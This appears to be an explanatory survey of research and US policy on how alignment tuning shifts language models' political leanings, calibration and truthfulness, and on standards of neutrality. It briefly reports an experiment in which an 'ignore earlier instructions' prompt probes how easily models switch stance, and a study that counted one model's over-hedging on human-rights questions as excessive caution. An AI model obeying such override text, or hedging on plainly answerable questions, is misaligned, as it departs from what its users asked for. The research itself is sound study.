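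The gain in following instructions is much clearer. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave base models survey questions with numbered options. On at least 95% of the questions, the models favoured option 1 regardless of its content. Supervised tuning taught them to choose an option according to its content. A fair assessment of what tuning makes worse has to include this gain too, because a well-calibrated model that cannot answer in the requested form is of limited use to most people.

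### Where expressed opinions come from

Bhatia and colleagues traced how a model's opinions change during tuning. They selected 550 prompts on 11 topics from an existing collection written by people in 75 countries, and rephrased them as questions where necessary. One example is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They collected five free-form answers to each question, and GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's classification 92% of the time.

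The first experiments applied supervised tuning to four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using two public data sets. WildChat contains real conversations with an earlier chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks and answers. Neither data set was meant to teach political views, but they had different effects. On immigration, WildChat raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

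The models had picked up the typical stance in their training data. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. A developer who chose between the two data sets based on how well they teach a model to follow instructions would also have chosen which stance the model tends to take, perhaps without knowing it.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO (which needs no reference model) with two standard sets of preference data. They describe the resulting changes as minimal. This is fair for most topics and methods, but on climate change SimPO raised support by 27 points and PPO by 20, both more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

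They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the better and worse answers in each pair differed mainly in style and seldom in stance. This is consistent with the formula for the penalised objective, under which supporting and opposing answers that earn equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had after supervised tuning.

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15. PPO changed nothing, apparently because the penalty kept the model close to its reference. A weaker penalty allowed more movement. When they marked the opposing answers as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, and the tuned model still reflected much of its starting point,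 as the formula predicts.

### Amplifying and undoing a lean

Liu and colleagues varied the balance of opinions in the training data. They chose US survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differed, using pairs of groups defined by politics (such as Democrats and Republicans), education, and religion. For each pair they built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers matching the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They tuned three base models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, in five ways. All five began with supervised tuning, and four continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above their average.

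The measure is the share of a model's answers that matched the first group, leaving out answers that matched neither. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic and 85% of the model's were, the model amplified the imbalance by 15 points. The table averages this amplification over the three models and three pairs of groups, for questions that were worded differently in the training set.

| Tuning path | Average amplification | Models whose lean the last stage could not remove |
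|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 15.4 points | None of 11, using a second round of supervised tuning |
| Supervised, then DPO | 16.5 points | At most 2 of 11 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 8.9 points | At most 2 of 11 |
| Supervised, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 points | 4 of 11 for Llama, 5 for Qwen, 8 for OLMo |
| Supervised, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 points | 3 of 11 for Llama, 7 for Qwen, none for OLMo |

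The highest possible average is 25 points, because a model trained on 90% Democratic answers can gain only ten points. Supervised tuning, alone or followed by DPO, therefore moved models about two-thirds of the way to giving one group's answer every time. One of the 45 averages behind the table was negative, which occurred for Qwen on education when DPO came last.

Part of the amplification comes from counting only each model's most likely answer. A model that gives the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question exactly reproduces a training set that is 70% Democratic, but scores 100% Democratic on this measure. When Liu and colleagues compared full probabilities instead, amplification was smaller on all five paths, especially for supervised tuning. It largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions the training set did not cover, the models moved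 towards the majority view, but usually by less than the imbalance in the data.

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, on party politics. Liu and colleagues used supervised tuning to create 11 versions of each model, ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then repeated the last stage of tuning on each version with all 11 mixtures, to try to bring it back to equal agreement with both parties.

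A second round of supervised tuning always worked, and a roughly balanced training set was enough. With DPO, a balanced set changed the models little, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers. The formula may explain this. Moving a model from 90% Democratic answers to 50% means dividing the odds by nine, which requires a reward gap of 2.2β. Starting from 99%, the gap must be 4.6β.

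GRPO has a different difficulty, because it can reward only answers that the model produces. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt. A model that gives the Republican answer 10% of the time has a 57% chance of producing it at least once in eight tries. If it gives that answer 1% of the time, the chance is 8%. When all eight answers are the same, the model learns almost nothing from them. Liu and colleagues set GRPO's penalty to zero, so a model's original tendencies can persist even when the training objective does not penalize departing from them.

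Two models with the same measured lean can also differ in how easily it changes. Some of the Llama models were balanced both after supervised tuning and at the end. When a prompt told these models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other side's answer, they switched on 58% of questions. Models that were balanced at the end but had begun with a clear lean switched on only 5% to 7%. (These figures are for models with two stages of tuning.)

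### How the form of a question affects measured lean

Findings conflict on whether tuning adds or removes political lean. On Rozado's questionnaires, most tuned models scored left of centre, while base models showed no lean. When Tam had models complete sentence openings, a base model produced partisan text and its tuned version produced balanced text. Much of this conflict probably comes from the format of the prompts.

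In a forced-choice questionnaire, a model must pick from a fixed list of answers. A base model might always pick the first option, much as the models in Liu and colleagues' test did. If the left-wing answer comes first in half the questions, that model's score is exactly neutral, even though its answers reflect no view. Liu and colleagues therefore declined to interpret their base models' answers as values. A base model that writes as a conservative in one answer and as a progressive in the next can also average out to the centre.

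The questionnaire can exaggerate a tuned model's small lean if the researcher records only the most likely answer, as in Liu and colleagues' main measure. It may also exclude the answer the model would give an ordinary user, which is often a summary of arguments on both sides.

Open-ended prompts allow that answer, so tuned models tend to look more balanced on them. They also show the range of partisan views a base model can express, which an average would hide. But someone has to judge the text, and the results depend more on how the prompt is worded, as they did in Tam's comparison. A judge may also call a base model's answer neutral because it was off topic. Bhatia and colleagues reduced this risk by adding "Response:" after each question to prompt their base models to answer it.

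This explanation combines results from different models and topics. A direct test would ask the same models the same questions in both forms, before and after tuning, and report how widely the answers vary as well as their average. The spread matters because a model that always gives both sides and one that alternates between opposing partisan attacks can both average zero.

### Effects of the method and of the data

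Researchers can separate the general effects of tuning from those of a particular data set by changing either the tuning method or the data while holding the other fixed. The direction of a model's opinions depends heavily on the data, as the WildChat and Alpaca results show. The method also affects how far the model moves and how much of its earlier lean remains, since Liu and colleagues got different results with different methods from the same mixture of opinions. Li and colleagues used only one preference data set, so the fall in truthfulness they found does not show that all tuning makes models less truthful.

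In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues (2024) tuned a newer model, Llama 3 8B, with three different methods and tested it for open and hidden bias against African Americans. In most cases the bias stayed about the same as in the base model or got worse. Changing the tuning method was not enough to remove the bias the model had learned earlier.

Tuning data can shift a model's opinions even when a reader would notice no opinions in it. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, including one of school mathematics, and used the answers to tune smaller models. In every case, the smaller model's opinions moved towards those of the model whose answers it was tuned on. A developer who checks a data set for political statements can therefore miss part of its effect.

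Overconfidence is the harm most consistently linked to tuning itself, though developers can avoid much of it. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found it in tuned models from several families, despite differences in their instruction data. It also found that label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty in each demonstrated answer, reduces the problem with almost no loss of accuracy. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared, and that calibration improved with further tuning designed to restore it.

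Poor calibration can also be corrected after tuning. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small base model's confidence to adjust that of a tuned model. This cut calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0% for GPT-4o, and from 25.2% to 5.4% for a Llama model tuned with supervised training and DPO. Lost variety is harder to restore. When the Olmo 3 researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy on hard tasks fell by up to 32%, and the answers remained as similar to each other as before.

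## Whether alignment tuning distorts a neutral model

According to the argument from multiplicity, alignment tuning does not distort a neutral original model, because none existed. But people who call tuning a distortion may instead mean that it moves a model away from the reference model where tuning started, from the truth, or from even-handedness. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Departure from the reference model

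Developers tune a model to change its answers, so a tuned model differs from its reference model. The divergence D(π ‖ π_ref) measures the size of that difference but doesn't show whether the change was for the better.

Suppose a reference model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time. Tuning that raises "Canberra" to 99% and tuning that lowers it to 77% both produce a divergence of 0.071.

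A critic who calls such a change a distortion has to explain why the starting point was worth preserving. Sometimes there is a good reason, as when a historian uses a model of old text to study how people wrote. But that reason comes from the historian's purpose and would hold no matter how prejudiced the old text was. The divergence also doesn't measure how far the final model is from the base model, because the reference model has usually been through supervised tuning already.

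### Departure from the truth

Researchers can test whether tuning makes a model less truthful without assuming the original was neutral, as long as they use questions with right answers. Suppose a base model answers 700 of 1,000 factual questions correctly and its tuned version answers 750. Tuning may have corrected 100 answers and spoiled 50. Most users are better off if the 50 are scattered at random, but if most of them concern one subject, such as crime statistics, tuning has made the model worse on that subject and the overall score doesn't show it. Researchers therefore have to compare the two versions question by question, or at least subject by subject.

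Results so far are mixed. Tuning made GPT-4 more factual, but it made four smaller models worse at rejecting common misconceptions, and tuned models are often overconfident. These are still faults even though the base models were not neutral, because a model that reproduces the prejudices of its training text can still become less truthful.

Many political statements mix facts with values. Whether a health policy "would be a disaster" depends partly on what it would cost and how many people it would cover, and partly on how much those things matter. Researchers can estimate the cost and coverage, and only those estimates can be tested for truth.

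### Departure from even-handedness

To claim that tuning has biased a model, a critic needs a standard of even-handedness, and different standards can lead to opposite verdicts on the same tuning. Suppose a reference model criticises a policy in 70% of its answers and defends it in 30%, and tuning changes this to 50% each. The tuned model could be more even-handed by one standard and less by another.

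| Standard | Share of critical answers it requires | Error of the reference model | Error of the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time for both sides | 50% | 20 points | 0 points |
| Match public opinion | 65% | 5 points | 15 points |
| Match specialists' opinion | 90% | 20 points | 40 points |

Tuning removed the bias by the standard of equal time and added to it by the other two. (The opinion figures are invented.)

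Some models can still be more biased than others. A third model that criticised the policy in only 5% of its answers would miss the three standards by 45, 60 and 85 points, more than either of the other models each time. People who disagree about the right standard could still agree that this model is the most biased of the three. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

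### The July 2025 order and the budget office's memo

The US government has made neutrality a condition for selling it language models. In the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order of July that year, President Trump wrote that ideological biases built into models "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output". He named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most pervasive of these ideologies and gave three examples:

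- An image model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. This is a departure from the truth, at least if the user wanted a realistic picture.
- Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. Here the complaint is uneven treatment, which anyone can check by swapping one word in the request.
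- A third model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Nobody can check this against a record. Most people would reject it because they think that preventing mass death matters more, which is itself a value judgement, though an easy one.

None of the examples compares a tuned model with its base model. The order's two rules rely on truth, even-handedness and the developer's intention. They do not depend on developers having added ideology to a model that had none, although the words "built into" suggest this. Federal agencies may buy only models that are truthful when users ask for facts and that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

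Its defenders have a reasonable case. The government is the customer and may specify what it wants. Trump also wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. The rule on intention reflects a real difference between picking up a lean from web pages and deliberately instilling one. A vendor can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing its judgements, for example by sharing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

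The order's account of ideology is less even-handed than its rules. The order names only one ideology, DEI, and counts the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem. But whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly a factual question, and a truthful model has to report the evidence for and against it. If an official treated any mention of the concept as a violation, the neutrality rule would conflict with the truthfulness rule.

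In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the rules. Agencies that need more can ask about the system prompt, the content filters, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the results of bias tests. The memo lapses after two years unless the office extends it.

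Vought's list covers both base training and later tuning, so the memo does not treat the base model as a neutral starting point. It also does not define neutrality. Its one concrete suggestion is to test pairs of prompts on political topics, which leaves the choice of topics and the scoring to the vendor. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A defender can answer that otherwise an official would decide what counts as neutral, and that agencies need room to adapt the rules. Vought notes, for example, that truthfulness will probably matter more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

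### Contract terms and the Pentagon's guidance

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, has drafted a clause that would make the two principles contractual duties. According to Alston & Bird, a law firm, the proposed clause would let the government test models against secret benchmarks. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions to contractors in the revised draft, which the GSA published in June 2026. These include written notice and a chance to fix a fault before the government ends a contract, and a cap on what the contractor pays for removing the system.

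The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) gives the objections of companies that sell to the government. Under the revised clause, a model "must be truthful" in answering factual questions. The coalition replied that no available model can guarantee this, and asked that the clause require commercially reasonable efforts instead. Even a model that is right 99.9% of the time would give about ten false answers a day if an agency asked it 10,000 factual questions daily. An agency could avoid the problem by specifying an error rate and a set of test questions.

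The coalition made a different complaint about neutrality, arguing that terms such as "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" have no objective test, so two contracting officers could judge the same model differently. It asked the GSA to supply testable criteria or adopt an established evaluation method. The three standards in the table above raise the same difficulty, but here the contractor may have to pay if the officer's standard differs from its own.

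Many contractors also build services on a model that another company developed. The coalition pointed out that the model's neutrality depends mostly on its training data and weights, which these contractors cannot change. It called this the behaviour of the "base model", meaning the model the contractor buys, which the developer has normally tuned already. The GSA's text partly covers this, since it forbids contractors to embed partisan judgements through the selection of training data as well as through tuning and system prompts. But that prohibition covers only a contractor's intentional acts, while the requirement that the model be neutral applies regardless of intent.

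The government's best argument for the stricter requirement is that it cares about the answers its staff receive, whoever caused the fault. A contractor that gets notice of a biased model can switch to another supplier, which the agency may be unable to do itself. This would justify holding contractors to a measurable standard, but the draft does not yet contain one.

The Pentagon followed in October 2026. Its contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, told the armed services that compliance with the White House's principles is mandatory and sent them three templates, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. One helps the office requesting a system decide how much a vendor must disclose, another tells vendors which documents to submit, and the third supplies contract wording, which units may adapt to the risk of each purchase. The guidance, as Harper describes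 it, repeats the principles of truth and neutrality and concentrates on paperwork. That is defensible because a contracting officer can check whether a vendor has submitted its bias tests, although the officer still has to decide whether those tests measure the right thing.

### Whether anti-discrimination rules force false outputs

In December 2025 Trump signed another order, this one on state AI laws. The order (Federal Register, 2025) singles out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, claiming that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a different impact on protected groups. The claim is hedged and concerns one law, and the order gives no example of such a result. Later sections assume that laws with this effect exist. They direct the Commerce Department to list state laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs", and the Federal Trade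 Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides them.

An anti-discrimination rule can produce false outputs, depending on what a developer changes to comply. In the example used earlier to explain the COMPAS dispute, 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 reoffend, and all the scores are exactly right. A developer could create the kind of case the order describes by lowering every score in group 1 by 10 percentage points and raising every score in group 2 by 10, so that both groups average 40%. Every forecast would then be wrong by 10 points, and the mean squared error would rise by 0.01.

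The developer could also leave the scores alone and change the threshold at which a court acts on them, or look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups. Neither requires a less accurate forecast. Decisions to lend money or release a prisoner can be unfair, but they aren't true or false. Defenders of the order can reply that many programs report only a label such as "high risk", which users read as a statement of fact, and that equalising error rates would change who gets the label. That is a fair objection to hiding the threshold, but the label was never purely factual, because someone had to decide how much risk counts as high.

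Events in Colorado have not tested the claim about falsehood. The AI company xAI sued the state in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. In its announcement, the department argued that the law denied people equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. This argument is about fairness and would apply even if every output were true. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), a court suspended enforcement later in April. In May the legislature replaced the law with rules on disclosure and consumer rights that take effect in January 2027.

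The FTC responded to the order on July 1, 2026 with a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* and took public comments until the end of that month. According to PPC Land's summary, the FTC reasons that AI companies advertise their products as aiming for the best and most accurate answer, and that consumers rely on this. The FTC therefore considers it deceptive for a company to secretly train its model to put another objective first, even to comply with a state law. Its example is a developer that trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception, and a company can avoid the charge by prominently disclosing its other objectives.

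The best version of the distortion complaint in the government's documents judges a model against the company's own promise, so it doesn't require a neutral original model. If a company advertises accuracy and deliberately trains its model to give an answer it knows to be false, the company has misled its customers, whatever the base model would have written. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the targeted conduct similarly, as steering a system away from the objectives that users request or reasonably expect.

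Critics attacked the draft mainly for assuming a baseline. *In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that there is no "unaltered" model for developers to return to. The groups noted that a language model can match its training text without matching the world, and compared asking whether a whole model is accurate to asking whether a search engine's algorithm is accurate. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), argued that developers create whatever accuracy and neutrality a model has. It asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century and got two different lists, neither of them wrong. All three chatbots named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude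 and Gemini added Henry Ford.

These objections refute the idea that every departure from a base model suppresses accuracy, but they are weaker against the narrower charge of deception. The three advocacy groups accept that individual factual claims in a model's output can be accurate or inaccurate, and the FTC could limit its policy to those. The draft would then apply to a false date or a doctored statistic but not to the list of influential Americans. However, such a policy would cover much less of what the FTC calls ideological steering.

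ZwillGen and the NCLC, a consumer law organisation, also dispute the assumption that reducing bias makes a model less accurate. ZwillGen notes that early facial recognition worked well on white men and poorly on many other people, and that better training data made it more accurate for everyone else. This is a good argument where a system works badly for some groups, but it does not cover every correction, since changing correct scores to equalise two groups makes those scores less accurate.

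Disclosure is the remedy in both the July 2025 order and the FTC's draft, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias. A company could therefore satisfy the government by disclosing its model's lean and still shift its users' opinions.

The three advocacy groups also raised a constitutional objection. They accept that the government may choose what it buys, so the July 2025 order may be lawful. But they argued that applying similar preferences to models sold to the public would make a federal agency the judge of which opinions are accurate. A later commission, they added, could use the same power against a model's answers on climate or vaccines. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, credited the FTC with drawing attention to problems in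 the state laws, but also discussed the risks of letting federal regulators decide what makes a model accurate.

### Eight approximations to neutrality

Fisher and colleagues set out to define even-handedness without assuming that any model, tuned or not, is neutral. They first argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also hard to judge by consequences, which no one can fully foresee, or by intentions, which no one can be sure of. A model that is neutral on average may still give a partisan answer, because its output is partly random.

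Fisher and colleagues concede that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance. An example is a rule that political principles should not rest on one view of the good life. They then propose eight approximations of neutrality, of which four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system and one to all the systems in use. The last column of the table gives a value judgement that each one requires, in several cases taken from the drawbacks they list.

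| Approximation | What happens | Judgement it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Which topics are too political, even if someone needs the information |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts and no direct answer | Which facts to mention, since stating current spending can look like approval of it |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Which views are reasonable |
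| Output transparency | The model labels its answer as biased | What counts as bias, and whether a warning is enough |
| Uniform neutrality | The system treats all users and similar topics alike | Which topics are similar |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's own views | Whether pleasing users matters more than exposing them to other opinions |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known leanings | Which leanings are worth reporting |
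| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among systems with different leanings | How much variety is enough, and which systems are too harmful to allow |

The approximations can conflict. Under reflective neutrality, a model gives a conservative and a progressive different answers about the same tax, while uniform neutrality requires the same answer for both. Some approximations also conflict with truthfulness. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political camps, so a model that gives every camp equal space may have to include weaker evidence. A buyer that demands both truth and neutrality, as the US government does, needs to decide which comes first when the two conflict.

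Fisher and colleagues put several kinds of political question to four models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1, to see which approximations of political neutrality they already used. The differences were large. On contested political opinions, GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers, while Llama took a side without saying so in 8.1% and R1 in 20.8%.

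The study also had to define the right response to each kind of question. For questions based on the UN's declaration of human rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer that didn't present competing views. Claude presented several views on 68.8% of these questions, which the study counted as excessive caution. A government that rejects part of the declaration might call Claude's answers the neutral ones. The grading is also somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and agreed with human checkers on 75% of a small sample.

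### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, and neither test uses a base model as its standard. OpenAI's test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from neutral to strongly partisan on either side. A language model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's partisan tone, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and declining to engage without good reason.

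Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grading model compares the depth and quality of the two answers. It also checks whether they acknowledge opposing views and how often the tested model refuses. This approach resembles the prompt pairs Vought suggested and is close to what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality.

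The way a tester combines the pairs affects the result. Suppose a grader marks essays out of 10. On half the topics a model's left-wing essay scores 9 and its right-wing essay 5, and on the other half the scores are reversed. If the tester subtracts the right-wing score from the left-wing score on each topic and averages the results, the measured bias is zero, but if the tester averages the size of the gap regardless of direction, it is 4 points. A model that refuses every request has no gap by either method, so the test needs a separate count of refusals.

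OpenAI's list is based partly on the judgement that an assistant should keep its political opinions to itself. Many people would agree, though Fisher and colleagues cite research in which users preferred models that reinforced their own views. Anthropic's pairs treat both requests as deserving equally good help. That is plausible for a dispute about tax rates, but equally persuasive essays on both sides of whether vaccines cause autism would be untruthful, so whoever writes the pairs has to decide which disputes have two respectable sides.

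Letting the public make that decision would still involve judgement. In a 2026 article quoted by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock warn that even raters who are representative of a society are likely to reproduce its current norms and biases. Raters in Texas and Sweden would probably disagree about which views on gun ownership are reasonable, and a developer that sells one model in both places has to choose whose answer to use or tune the model differently for each place.
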